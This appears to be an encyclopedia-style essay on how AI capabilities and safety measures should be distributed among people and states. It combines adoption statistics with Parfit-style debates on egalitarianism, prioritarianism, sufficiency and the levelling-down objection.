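# How Evenly AI Capabilities and Safety Measures Should Be Distributed Across Users and States

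## What is being distributed, among whom, and how unequally?

Political philosophers have long asked how income, land and medical care should be distributed. The same question arises for access to advanced AI and for protection from what others do with it. *AI capability* means what a person or state can do with the AI systems available to them, such as designing drugs. *Safety measures* are whatever lowers the chance or size of harm from AI: safeguards in models, defensive tools, testing and emergency capacity. Both vary widely between users and between states. Philosophers disagree about whether such unevenness is bad in itself or only because of its effects. Ideals of equality developed for money may also be a poor fit for AI, which people can copy at almost no cost and use against one another.

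Suppose a model can find flaws in software, and it spots a mistake in the code of a program that stores X-ray images that would let an outsider take the program over. A hospital's security staff can use the finding to repair the program. A criminal can use it to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. A government's agencies might warn every hospital in the country, or they might keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on a rival. The model's output is the same in all these cases, so the result depends on who has it first, what they want, and whether the hospital has anyone free to install the repair.

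### Five things to share out

"Equal access to AI" could mean equal shares of at least five things, and a hospital can have some without the others.

One thing being distributed is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests. A hospital or a criminal with a copy can keep using it without anyone's permission. But running the model also takes inference compute, the computing power used each time a model answers or acts, and a thorough search of a large program may take a great many answers. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine unequal access to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. They point out that once a model's weights are published, users are still limited by computing power and engineering skill,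 and richer users have more of both.

Most people use AI in a third way, through a service, where the model stays on the provider's machines and customers send it requests over the internet. This saves the hospital the cost and trouble of running the model itself. But according to Sharp and colleagues, the hospital may be unable to adapt the weights to its private data, has limited control over updates, and depends on the provider for access. The provider's control also allows it to refuse to help with an attack or close the attacker's account, which nobody can do when the attacker has a copy on their own computer.

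A model's benefits are another thing to distribute, and they can go to people who don't use it. A model that finds security flaws can help keep a patient's records safe even if she has never heard of it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing to making them. They separate this claim from the claims that people should have the *opportunity* to benefit, that they should have a say in how the technology is governed, and that someone should control its risks. The distinction matters in practice because a country with few AI users could still benefit substantially if one national laboratory used AI to design medicines and the health service gave them out free.

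The remaining item is protection from harm. The hospital can possess some of its protection, such as a repair or a trained emergency team. Its protection also depends on restrictions on others, since the hospital is safer if the criminal cannot get the model's help. Giving everyone more use of the model can therefore leave some people with less protection without taking anything from them.

### Four properties of goods

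These things also differ in kind. Four properties do most of the work in the arguments about sharing them.

A *non-rival good* is one that a person can use without leaving less of it for others. Model weights are non-rival because a university in Nairobi can download an open model without leaving less of it for a university in Oslo. Inference compute is rival because a chip running one hospital's code can't be used by another hospital at the same time. So a company can give its weights away to everyone and still have to ration the service it runs on them.

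An *excludable good* is one that someone can keep others from using, by price, law or technical means. A model behind a paid service is excludable because the provider can charge for it, check who the customer is or block a whole country. Model weights are excludable only while they stay secret, since nobody can recall the copies once they are public. A good can be both non-rival and excludable, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the design for obstetric forceps, which other practitioners could have used without using it up. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the forceps in the early 1600s and hid the design for more than three generations, carrying the instrument in closed bags and using it under surgical drapes. Mothers and children died before forceps became standard, which happened only after the surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly showed a similar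 device of his own in 1723.

The Chamberlens stood to lose their lead over competitors, which was a *positional good*, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. AI agents that bargain are a modern example. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to negotiate and bid against one another on their users' behalf. A tenant whose agent bargains better than the landlord's may get a lower rent. Once both have the same agent, the tenant loses that advantage, although both may still save time. By contrast, an agent that translates a letter from the tax office is worth about as much to the person who needs it no matter how many neighbours have one.

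Finally, a *dual-use good* serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a chemist can use a model that predicts how poisonous molecules are to rule out dangerous drug candidates or to find poisons.

The weights of a strong flaw-finding model have all four properties to some degree. They are non-rival, excludable until they leak, clearly dual-use, and positional to the extent that a hospital must find a flaw before a criminal does. When people argue about fair shares, they usually have in mind something closer to a loaf of bread, which is rival and excludable but barely dual-use or positional.

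### Persons and states

A measure of equality also has to specify its unit, such as states or individual people. Two hypothetical countries, Arvel and Brune, each have ten million people. Their governments have signed identical contracts for the same model, each with enough inference compute for ten million hours of agent work a month. Arvel gives every resident an account with one hour a month. Brune gives 1,000 hours each to 10,000 people in its ministries and largest firms, and none to the other 9,990,000. Access is equal between the two states, both in total and per head, but highly unequal among people in Brune.

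If Brune's population grew to forty million under the same contract, the two states would still hold equal totals, but Brune would have a quarter as much per person as Arvel. This might not trouble someone who cares about equality between states, perhaps because states bargain with and threaten one another, but someone who cares about equality between people would see a shortfall even if Brune divided its hours equally among its people.

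AI capabilities can also be distributed evenly among users but unevenly among states. Every citizen of a small country might have a good chatbot from a foreign company while the government holds no model weights and no large computers. The citizens would be level with people elsewhere for as long as the company kept serving them, but the state would be in a weak position the whole time.

Figures on the use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, show the same ambiguity. Anthropic (2026) lists the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the leaders in overall use. An earlier edition of the same index, from September 2025, compared each country's use with its working-age population. India's use was 0.27 times what its population would predict, Nigeria's was 0.2 times and Singapore's was 4.6 times. India is thus among the countries that use Claude most, but the average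 working-age Indian uses it far less than the average working-age person worldwide. A report on "India's access to AI" could accurately lead with either fact.

### How unequal use is now

The broadest count of users is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI tool (a system that produces text, images or code on request) during a given period. The world figure was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% a quarter earlier, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Microsoft's figures were 28.8% for the richer Global North and 16.2% for the poorer Global South. Differences between individual countries are much larger. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and 49.9% for Ireland. The United States, home to many of the leading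 developers, stood at about 33%.

The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), but the ratio hardly changed. Microsoft (2026) gave rates of 27.5% for the North and 15.4% for the South in the first quarter. The northern rate was about 1.8 times the southern one in both quarters, and use in each group grew by roughly 5%. People who object to the gap therefore have to decide which measure they are objecting to.

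If the world figure is the population-weighted average of the two groups, the same percentages imply that about four-fifths of working-age people and about two-thirds of generative AI users live in the Global South. The South has most of the users because of its larger population, even though people there are much less likely to use AI than people in the Global North.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind these numbers, which starts from anonymized records of activity on Microsoft's products and adjusts them for how many people have computers and how many use phones instead. The original version covered 147 economies. The estimates depend more on the adjustment where most people go online only by phone, which is likely to be in poorer countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds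 that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The results also depend on which population is measured. Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026) reports that 19.1% of working-age people in Brazil used AI in early 2026 by Microsoft's estimate, while 32% of internet users there said they had used such tools in 2025, and it warns against treating the two figures as equivalent.

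More seriously, a count of users treats a student who asked one question in June the same as a firm that runs a thousand agents all day. Sharp and colleagues divide inequality in access to agents into availability, quality and quantity, and Microsoft's measure covers only availability. Even within availability, they distinguish whether an agent is offered in a country from whether a person there can afford it, understand it and use it in her own language. They expect broad access to basic systems but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses, because providers charge more for stronger models and for large numbers of agents. Anthropic's figures loosely fit this forecast. Singapore's use of Claude per working-age person was 23 times Nigeria's, while the ratio between Microsoft's two groups was 1.8 to 1. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure compares two countries' use of one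 company's product, while Microsoft's averages over two large groups of countries and counts any generative AI tool.

Income explains much of the pattern, though researchers dispute how much. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per head had about 0.7% higher use of Claude per working-age person. Its January 2026 report repeated that income explains uneven adoption well. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*, that report draws on a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records of programs calling the model directly, all from one week of November 2025. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reworked the same data and concluded that income does not explain adoption well in middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If Strauss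 is right, those countries may have more room to raise use without first growing rich. Better language support is one plausible way to do so, since Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages.

Using a hosted model requires an internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, published its latest estimates of internet use in November 2026. It estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of humanity, use the internet, whatever the speed or cost, and that 2 billion are offline (ITU 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries, so some two-thirds of people in the poorest countries cannot use a hosted model, however cheap it becomes. Use also varies within countries. Worldwide, 82% of city dwellers use the internet, compared with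 63% of people in rural areas, and 79% of men do, compared with 74% of women. Price is part of the reason people are offline. In the UN's least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target of 2%.

People also need more than an internet connection. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) says that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. ITU's revised estimate of the number of people offline that year was 2.1 billion, so Microsoft's figure must include well over a billion people who are online but lack something else, such as digital skills or reliable electricity.

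Computing power is harder to count by country. A data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company in a second and answer requests from a third, so a national figure depends on which of these is counted. Microsoft has one index for where the capacity to run AI at scale exists and another for where people use it. The United Arab Emirates' lead in users doesn't show whether the country could keep a model running if foreign providers withdrew. At the top of the supply chain, the concentration is first in firms and then in states. Sharp and colleagues observe that only a few large technology companies can afford to train the general-purpose models on which agents run.

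These figures measure neither the benefits of AI nor protection from its harms. According to Világgazdaság, Microsoft cautions that a high share of users does not show how much a country gains, because people may use AI without making firms more productive or decisions better.

### Three questions about equality

In Brune, with its original ten million people, a reformer might want to divide the agent hours evenly, one to each resident. An argument about her plan could concern any of three things.

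They may disagree about whether an even split is *good in itself*. Someone who thinks it is will count the evenness in the plan's favour even if the plan stops the 10,000 current users from designing medicines for the whole country. That person could still oppose the plan if they think the lost medicines matter more.

Or they may disagree about its *effects*, where evidence can help. The thousandth hour may be worth much less to a ministry than the first hour is to a farmer. Sharp and colleagues cite findings that returns can fall steeply when someone adds more agents of the same kind. But some tasks need many hours in one place, and some of ten million new users will want to hack into hospitals.

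The remaining disagreement is over what should be equal. Equal hours will not produce equal results, because people differ in their skill at turning an agent's output into something useful. Equal results might require unequal hours, and equal protection might require denying some people access to certain models. It is also possible to believe that everyone is owed something without believing that everyone is owed the same. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that all people are entitled to benefit from advanced technology, which is compatible with some benefiting far more than others. They concede that one of their arguments, from human rights, strongly supports sharing technology where basic needs go unmet but no longer applies once those needs are met.

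## Is equal access worth having even when it helps no one?

Suppose that Arvel and Brune again have ten million people each, but that a company has leased its model to Arvel alone. Suppose too that everyone within a country is equally well off, so one number can stand for each country. On a scale of well-being, people in Arvel are at 9 and people in Brune are at 4, written (9, 4). A regulator could make the company switch the model off, which would result in (4, 4). Alternatively, the company could serve both countries from the same chips. The model would run more slowly, and fewer people in Brune know how to use it, so the result would be (7, 6).

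The shutdown makes access perfectly equal, but Arvel loses five points and nobody in Brune gains. In June 2026, an order against foreign users similarly ended in a shutdown for everyone. Hardly anyone would recommend a shutdown purely for the sake of equality, but philosophers disagree about whether it would have anything in its favour, because they disagree about whether equality is worth having apart from its effects.

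The figures measure how well people's lives go rather than how much access they have, and they already include every side effect. If the shutdown also protected Brune from cyberattacks, Brune would end up above 4, and equality would no longer help no one. Each point represents the same size of benefit anywhere on the scale, so a rise from 4 to 5 does as much for a person as a rise from 8 to 9. Without that assumption, nobody could ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

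### Two ways to object to inequality

In *Equality or Priority?* (1991), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. *Telic* egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, so an outcome is worse in one way whenever some people are worse off than others. *Deontic* egalitarians object to inequality when it is unjust. On Parfit's account, injustice always involves wrongdoing, so they object to how an inequality arose or how people maintain it.

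A telic egalitarian can object to (9, 4) from the numbers alone, but a deontic egalitarian needs to know how the inequality came about. If people in Brune wrote half the text used to train the model and the company then shut them out, they could argue that everyone who helps to produce something should share in it. If the company had planned to serve both countries equally until a storm cut the only cable to Brune, it is unclear that anyone has done wrong.

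Parfit uses a similar case, in which someone is about to share out goods equally when a gust of wind blows them into unequal shares. If the only reason for equal shares was to avoid favouritism, the result needs no correction, because no one chose it. But a telic egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, has a reason to redistribute the goods whatever caused the inequality.

The two views also tend to differ in scope. If inequality is bad in itself, it's hard to see why it should matter where or when people live. Parfit accepts that a telic egalitarian should regret that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now. Many deontic views apply only within a community, or only among people who contribute to a joint product. On such views, the gap between Arvel and Brune need not concern anyone. Parfit notes that because the largest inequalities are global, an egalitarian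 of this sort may call for less worldwide redistribution than a utilitarian, who cares only about total benefits.

Much of what people dislike about unequal access to AI is its effects. Inequality can cause conflict and envy, and it can put some people in the power of others. People who object for these reasons value equality as a means. (Relational egalitarians build their theory around the concern about power, because they understand equality as freedom from domination.) Parfit set such effects aside by imagining a *Divided World*, in which two halves of humanity don't know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Either half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 140.

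Anyone who prefers 140 for everyone to 100 for one half and 200 for the other can't appeal to envy or domination, because the two halves never meet, or to injustice, because nobody has done anything wrong. They could say that the inequality is bad in itself, as a telic egalitarian would, or that the people at 100 are badly off and helping them matters more for that reason, whether or not anyone is at 200.

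### Ranking the three outcomes

Parfit calls that last thought the Priority View, and others call it *prioritarianism*. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. He compares badly off people to climbers at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if no one were lower down. *Sufficientarians* hold instead that what matters is that everyone has enough.

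A simple formula for each view shows how they differ. Let *a* be the well-being of people in Arvel and *b* that of people in Brune. Someone who cares only about telic equality wants the gap between *a* and *b* to be small. A prioritarian can add the square roots, √*a* + √*b*, and want a high total. A sufficientarian who sets "enough" at 5 can count the countries below that level.

| | Only Arvel has the model (9, 4) | Shutdown (4, 4) | Slower shared access (7, 6) |
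|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Gap | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 5 | 4 | about 5.1 |
| Countries below 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who cares only about the gap ranks the shutdown first, shared access second and Arvel's monopoly last. Prioritarians and sufficientarians both rank shared access first, the monopoly second and the shutdown last. A utilitarian also ranks the shutdown last but is indifferent between the other two, since each totals 13.

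The square root gives priority to the worse off because each extra point adds less to the score than the one before. When Brune goes from 4 to 6 under shared access, the score rises by about 0.45, and when Arvel drops from 9 to 7, it falls by only about 0.35. Other formulas would give the worse off more or less priority, and Parfit says the Priority View doesn't specify how much priority is right.

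Prioritarians hold that extra well-being matters less, morally, the more of it a person already has. This differs from the familiar point that the thousandth hour of agent time does less good than the first. That point is about how much well-being an hour produces, and utilitarians accept it too.

### The levelling-down objection

*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making the better off worse off while nobody gains. Parfit named the objection that critics build on it. Applied to the shutdown, it runs as follows:

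1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes an outcome better in at least one way, however the removal comes about.
2. The shutdown removes the inequality between Arvel and Brune.
3. So, if inequality is bad in itself, (4, 4) is better than (9, 4) in at least one way.
4. But (4, 4) is not better than (9, 4) in any way, because it is worse for Arvel and no better for Brune.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

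The argument is valid, and its first three steps are hard to dispute, so its success depends mostly on step 4, the claim that *nothing* about the shutdown would be good. This is stronger than saying the shutdown would be wrong or would make things worse overall, both of which a telic egalitarian can accept. Parfit gives a harsher example. If it's bad in itself that some people can see while others are blind, it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their eyes, even if the blind gained nothing. He thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

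Deontic egalitarians can avoid it because they don't claim that inequality is bad in itself. They therefore can't say that 140 for everyone is the better outcome in the Divided World, and they have a weaker case for reconnecting Brune if the storm cut it off.

### Letting other values outweigh equality

The most common reply is *pluralism*, the view that equality is one value among several and that others can outweigh it. A pluralist might score each outcome as its total well-being minus some weight, *k*, times the gap. The monopoly scores 13 − 5*k* and the shutdown scores 8, so the monopoly is better overall if *k* is below 1 and worse if *k* is above 1.

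Parfit calls people who sometimes prefer to level down *Strong Egalitarians*, and those who never do *Moderates*. Critics often treat the Moderate view as trivial, arguing that equality can't matter much if it never outweighs the benefit in cases like the shutdown. Parfit's answer is that when Arvel gains and Brune doesn't lose, the gap can grow only by as much as Arvel gains, so a large increase in inequality always comes with a large benefit. In the formula, each point that Arvel loses by levelling down lowers both the total and the gap by one point. Any weight below 1 therefore always rules out levelling down.

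Such a weight can still change decisions elsewhere. Suppose that neither country has a model, so both are at 4, and that a new one would lift Arvel to 7 but push Brune down to 2 by taking away its customers. The total would rise from 8 to 9. With *k* at one half, though, the new outcome scores only 6.5, so a Moderate would reject it. (A prioritarian using square roots would very narrowly accept it, at 4.06 against 4.)

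Pluralism answers the charge that egalitarians want to switch off everyone's computers, but it's less clear that it answers the objection. Some Moderates say that a moral theory should be judged only by its overall verdicts. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, disagrees, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. If someone thought a famine slightly less bad when its victims were left-handed, they would be mistaken even if handedness never changed a decision.

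Parfit seems right about this, so pluralists still need a reason to reject step 4. The usual reason is fairness. People in Brune are worse off under (9, 4), though they did nothing to deserve it.

### Can an outcome be better if it is better for nobody?

Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, suspects that people find step 4 obvious because they accept a much more general principle, which he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect if there is nobody for whom it is better or worse in any respect. If the Slogan is true, step 4 follows immediately. Temkin thinks it is false and offers counterexamples that have nothing to do with equality.

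In the first, which he adapts from Parfit, a generation can have children now and use up its natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If it waits, different children will be born. If it uses everything up, the parents are better off. Their children have harder lives than the later children would have had, but they can't complain of being worse off, since they would otherwise not exist. Using up the resources is therefore worse for nobody, yet most people think it is the worse choice.

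Defenders of the Slogan can repair it by comparing how well people fare in each outcome, whoever they turn out to be. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, lists the philosopher Nils Holtug among those who do this and agrees that it deals with the case of the children. The repair doesn't help with Temkin's other main example, in which the worst mass murderers enjoy a better afterlife than the saints. The saints are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, but many people still think that something has gone wrong.

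The philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin asked him to suppose that the saints know nothing about the murderers, or that they know and, because they are saints, are pleased for them. He then asked Broome to imagine a world containing only murderers, all of whom have wonderful afterlives that they don't deserve. This is presumably not bad for the murderers, and no one else exists for it to be bad for. Broome answered that there is no injustice in that world, because desert is about how people fare relative to one another.

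Insisting that injustice is always bad for somebody raises a further problem. An egalitarian could likewise say that inequality is always bad for people in Brune, even when it has no effect on them. Critics could then keep the Slogan, but they could no longer use it against equality.

In another of Temkin's examples, which is closer to AI, a few people find rare berries that make them immortal, and nobody else dies any sooner. A child who has to die complains that this isn't fair, because her friend Katie doesn't have to. Temkin thinks she is right, and that the situation is bad in one way even though it is worse for no one. He doesn't claim that it would be better overall if nobody had found the berries. If a model designed life-extending drugs that reached only people in Arvel, a child in Brune could make the same complaint.

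But it isn't obvious what the complaint is. The child presumably wants some berries. If Katie's berries wore off and she became mortal again, a telic egalitarian would have to say that this partly put things right. Many people will feel that it did nothing for the child, which suggests they were troubled by how much the child was missing rather than by how far ahead Katie was.

In 2012 Parfit answered that the objection doesn't rely on the Slogan. Someone can believe that keeping a promise makes an outcome better even when it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in everyone becoming equally badly off. He suspects that many people who think they value equality will find, when they consider such cases, that they care about the well-being of the worse off.

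Temkin finds this position puzzling. Once critics have dropped the Slogan, he says, they are only insisting that the egalitarian is wrong, not arguing for it. He may be asking too much of them, since people also rely on direct judgements when they decide that the murderers' happy afterlife is bad. Temkin has refuted a popular argument for step 4, but he hasn't shown that step 4 is false. A telic egalitarian can reasonably keep her view if the unfairness of (9, 4) still seems bad to her after she sets aside her sympathy for the people at 4. For someone who sees nothing bad once that sympathy is set aside, Temkin's examples provide little reason to start believing in equality.

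### Counting equality only when somebody gains

A tempting compromise is *conditional egalitarianism*, which holds that greater equality makes an outcome better only if it benefits someone. Narrowing the gap would then count in favor of shared access, because people in Brune gain from it, but not in favor of the shutdown. Many supporters of wider access seem to have this view in mind.

But a harmful change can be broken into steps that each benefit someone. Michael Weber's *Prioritarianism* (2014) describes a way to level down in two stages, neither of which is itself levelling down. In the AI example, a first policy might change the outcome from (9, 4) to (3, 5). Brune gains a point and the gap shrinks from 5 to 2. A second policy then changes the outcome to (4, 4). Arvel, now the worse-off country, gains a point and the gap disappears.

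Both steps meet the condition, so a conditional egalitarian should say that (3, 5) is better than (9, 4) as far as equality goes, and that (4, 4) is better than (3, 5). If "better as far as equality goes" is transitive, (4, 4) must also be better than (9, 4) in that respect. But the move from (9, 4) to (4, 4) is the shutdown, and conditional egalitarians introduced the condition to avoid calling the shutdown better in that respect. They must either accept that it is better in one way or deny that these comparisons are transitive.

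The condition also lets a tiny gain determine whether closing the gap counts at all, which is hard to believe. Suppose a new policy would put both countries at 4.01. It is almost exactly as bad for Arvel as the shutdown, but since everyone in Brune gains a hundredth of a point, closing the gap counts in full. With a weight of 1.2 on the gap, the monopoly scores 7 and the new policy scores 8.02. A conditional egalitarian who used that weight would prefer both countries at 4.01 to the monopoly, but would give no credit for equality if both were at 4.

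The view seems more plausible as a claim about what people owe one another. Parfit suggests that people who are worse off through no fault of their own might have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. People in Brune could then demand access from the company without having any reason to want Arvel's access switched off. Such claims don't have to produce a single ranking of outcomes, so the two-stage argument is weaker against them. But anyone who defends the view this way has become a deontic egalitarian.

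The economist S. Subramanian (2011), in *Are egalitarians really vulnerable to the Levelling-Down Objection*, tries a different restriction. His pluralist makes only two kinds of judgement. If two outcomes have the same total, the more equal one is better. If two outcomes are perfectly equal, the one with the larger total is better. She can therefore prefer (7, 6) to (9, 4), since both add up to 13, and (7, 7) to (4, 4), since both are perfectly equal. But she doesn't have to say that (4, 4) is better than (9, 4) in any way, because their totals differ. Subramanian concludes that the objection defeats only *pure* egalitarians, who care about nothing but equality.

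Real choices about access will rarely involve equal totals. Sharing might give (6, 6), a total one point lower than under Arvel's monopoly, (9, 4). In such cases, Subramanian compares both outcomes with an equal split of the larger total, here (6.5, 6.5). That split is only slightly better than (6, 6), because little well-being is lost, but much better than (9, 4), because that outcome is so unequal. So (6, 6) is better than (9, 4).

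This is a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it may undo the restriction. If we mark (9, 4) down for its inequality before comparing it with (6, 6), we presumably mark it down by the same amount before comparing it with (4, 4), which has no inequality. The shutdown would still be worse overall if the lost well-being counted for more, but it would be better in terms of equality, and step 3 of the objection is only the claim that it is better in one respect.

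### Are prioritarians exposed to the objection too?

Prioritarians seem able to reject the shutdown easily. It lowers the score from 5 to 4 under the square-root formula, which does not count inequality, so narrowing the gap adds nothing. But the philosopher Ingmar Persson has argued that prioritarians are no better placed than telic egalitarians.

One of his arguments, which Weber quotes, concerns the average moral value of benefits. The benefits that Arvel loses in a shutdown have the least moral value, since they took people from 4 up to 9, so losing them raises the average value of those that remain. The square roots confirm this. Under the monopoly, 13 points of well-being have a moral value of 5, or about 0.38 each. After the shutdown, 8 points have a value of 4, or 0.5 each. So levelling down improves something even by a prioritarian's own measure.

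Weber answers that prioritarians want the total value to be high and care about the average only so far as it contributes to the total. Levelling down might also raise the percentage of people who like scrambled eggs, he says, but that wouldn't embarrass anyone who doesn't value liking scrambled eggs. He gives much the same answer to Campbell Brown, who argues that prioritarians must at least admit that the shutdown is better *in respect of equality*. They can admit this because they don't value equality for its own sake. A telic egalitarian can't give the same answer, because she does.

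That seems a good reply, provided that prioritarians state their view carefully. Weber shows that a careless version can lead to a shutdown through two moves that each count as an improvement. This version multiplies a person's whole gain or loss by a weight that depends on where the person started, for example one divided by the square of the starting level. The countries start at (9, 4) and end at (4, 4). In the first move, Arvel falls to 4, half of Brune falls to 3 and the other half rises to 10. This counts as an improvement because the large gain goes to people who started at 4. In the second move, everyone goes to 4. This also counts as an improvement because the small gain to the people at 3 outweighs the large loss to those at 10, whose high starting level gives their loss little weight.

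The mistake is to count the same six points as worth more when gained than when lost. With square roots, each point has its own fixed value, so those gains and losses cancel out and Arvel's loss remains.

Persson's other argument is harder to answer. As Temkin restates it, prioritarians can't defend their view by claiming that outcomes matter only through their effects on people. Suppose the countries are at (8, 4), and an upgrade can give one point to either of them. The benefit is the same size in both cases, yet a prioritarian says that (8, 5) is a better outcome than (9, 4), with a score of 5.06 against 5. The extra goodness comes from who receives the benefit, not from any extra benefit to anybody. A prioritarian who accepts goodness of that kind can't object to egalitarians that whatever is good must be good for someone.

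This means that a prioritarian needs a reason other than the Slogan to reject telic equality, though the shutdown looks no better to her than before. She can say at most that she finds nothing good in the shutdown and that her theory, unlike the egalitarian's, doesn't imply otherwise.

She could also stop ranking outcomes. Andrew Williams (2012), in *The Priority View Bites the Dust?*, distinguishes a telic version of the Priority View from a deontic one, which is about what people ought to do for one another. In one deontic form he describes, everyone has a claim to other people's help, and being better off weakens a person's claim only when it conflicts with someone else's. The shutdown is then simply waste, because it leaves claims in Arvel unmet without meeting any in Brune. Shared access does involve conflicting claims, and Brune's should take priority if the benefits are of similar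 size. This approach avoids Persson's second argument. But deontic egalitarians don't face the levelling-down problem either, and Weber doubts that deontic prioritarians have any advantage over them.

### Is it sufficient that everyone has enough?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that economic equality doesn't matter in itself and that what matters is that everyone has enough. On this view, someone who worries that people in Brune can't get medical advice should ask whether people there have what they need for a decent life, not how much Arvel has. Temkin calls Frankfurt's article highly influential but thinks most of it attacks a straw man, because most egalitarians object to gaps in how well people's lives go, not to gaps in money as such.

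Roger Crisp extended the idea to well-being. As Temkin presents Crisp's view, an impartial spectator would feel compassion for people who are badly off, and more of it the worse off they are, but none for people whose lives are good enough. The worse off therefore have priority only below that threshold. Benefits above it still count, but it doesn't matter who gets them.

In Crisp's example, two groups in Beverly Hills both live very well. Fine wine could raise the welfare of 10 rich people from 80 to 82, or of 10,000 super-rich people from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks it somewhat absurd to favor the 10 because they are worse off. Similarly, if everyone could rely on an excellent AI tutor and a reliable AI medical assistant, it might seem fussy to worry about who got the slightly faster version.

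A sufficientarian's ranking depends heavily on where she draws the line. If the line is at 5, the shutdown is the worst of the three outcomes because it leaves both countries short. If it is at 4, nobody is short in any of them, so counting those below the line gives her no reason to object to the shutdown. To explain why it would be bad, she has to say, as Crisp does, that benefits above the line count for something. Counting those below the line can also have unpleasant results when there isn't enough for everyone. With 8 points to divide and the line at 5, she would prefer (5, 3) to (4, 4), taking a point from one struggling country to bring the other up to the line.

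The main objection to sufficiency is that inequality can seem to matter even among people who have enough. Temkin imagines two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who both have wonderful lives, though Andrea's is slightly better in every respect. Andrea also regularly finds $20 bills on walks, while Becky never does. If Temkin saw a bill while walking with them, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. Neither daughter needs compassion, but it still seems better for Becky to be the lucky one this time.

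Suppose that Arvel and Brune have shared access and are at (7, 6), and that an upgrade can give one more point to either. A sufficientarian with a threshold of 5 has no reason to choose Brune. Telic egalitarians do, because they want to close the gap, and so do prioritarians, because (7, 7) scores 5.29 by the square-root formula and (8, 6) scores 5.28. Crisp might say that this tiny difference shows how little is at stake among people who are all doing well.

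Temkin thinks more than this is at stake, and he varies the story to show it. In one version the sisters are the best-off people in the world. In another their lives are exactly as good, but they are by far the worst off. A prioritarian has to say that finding $20 matters just as much in either world. Temkin thinks it matters more in the second, because it would be fairer for the luck to go to people at the bottom. His reply to sufficientarians is therefore partly a reply to prioritarians too. Anyone who agrees with him about the second world cares about how people compare with each other, not only about how well each person is doing.

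It is unclear how many people share that reaction when nothing else changes. In practice, falling behind others tends to have consequences. If schools and employers in Brune start to assume that everyone has a good model, life without one gets harder, and a sufficientarian can raise the threshold for what counts as enough. She would then care about what other people have, but only because it affects that threshold.

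### How much equal access is worth on each view

For someone who values equality for its own sake, the more practical question is how much loss to accept for the sake of sharing a model. They will hardly ever have to decide whether to switch it off for everyone and help no one. Suppose Arvel is at 9 and Brune is at 4, and sharing access would put both countries at the same level. How high would that level have to be for sharing to be as good as leaving them where they are?

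A utilitarian would require both countries to reach 6.5, because sharing must not reduce the total. A prioritarian who uses square roots would require 6.25. A Moderate who gives the gap a weight of one half would accept anything above 5.25, and a sufficientarian would accept 5. Someone who cared only about the gap would accept any level, however low. If sharing put both countries at 6, the Moderate and the sufficientarian would choose it, but the utilitarian and this prioritarian would leave the model with Arvel.

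These figures depend on the weights, and a prioritarian who gave more priority to the worse off would accept a lower level. So one choice between two policies can't show whether a person believes in equality or in priority. A better test is whether the value of helping Brune changes when Arvel's level does. Suppose Arvel drops from 9 to 2 while Brune stays at 4. For a prioritarian, an extra point for Brune is worth the same as before. For a Moderate with a weight of one half, its value falls from 1.5 to 0.5, because helping Brune used to narrow the gap and would now widen it.

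None of these people values equal *access* for its own sake, because they all care about how well off people are. If Brune needed more access than Arvel to be equally well off, a telic egalitarian should welcome the extra access, but someone who thinks access itself must be equal would have to object.

It is hard to see what would justify the objection. Access to a model is useful because of what people can do with it, so it would be strange to care about equal access but not about equal benefits from it. Parfit repeats Robert Nozick's point that egalitarians who limit their view to resources have trouble explaining why. The limit would not save them from levelling down either, because they would still have to say that it was in one way better if a natural disaster destroyed Arvel's data centres and nobody gained.

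A deontic egalitarian has a more natural reason to care about access. Parfit mentions the idea that anyone who distributes things needs a moral reason to give some people more than others. Nobody distributes the wind, but a company or a government usually decides who gets access to an advanced model. People in Brune can ask the company why it leased the model only to Arvel. If the company had no good answer, they would have a complaint even if they already had enough.

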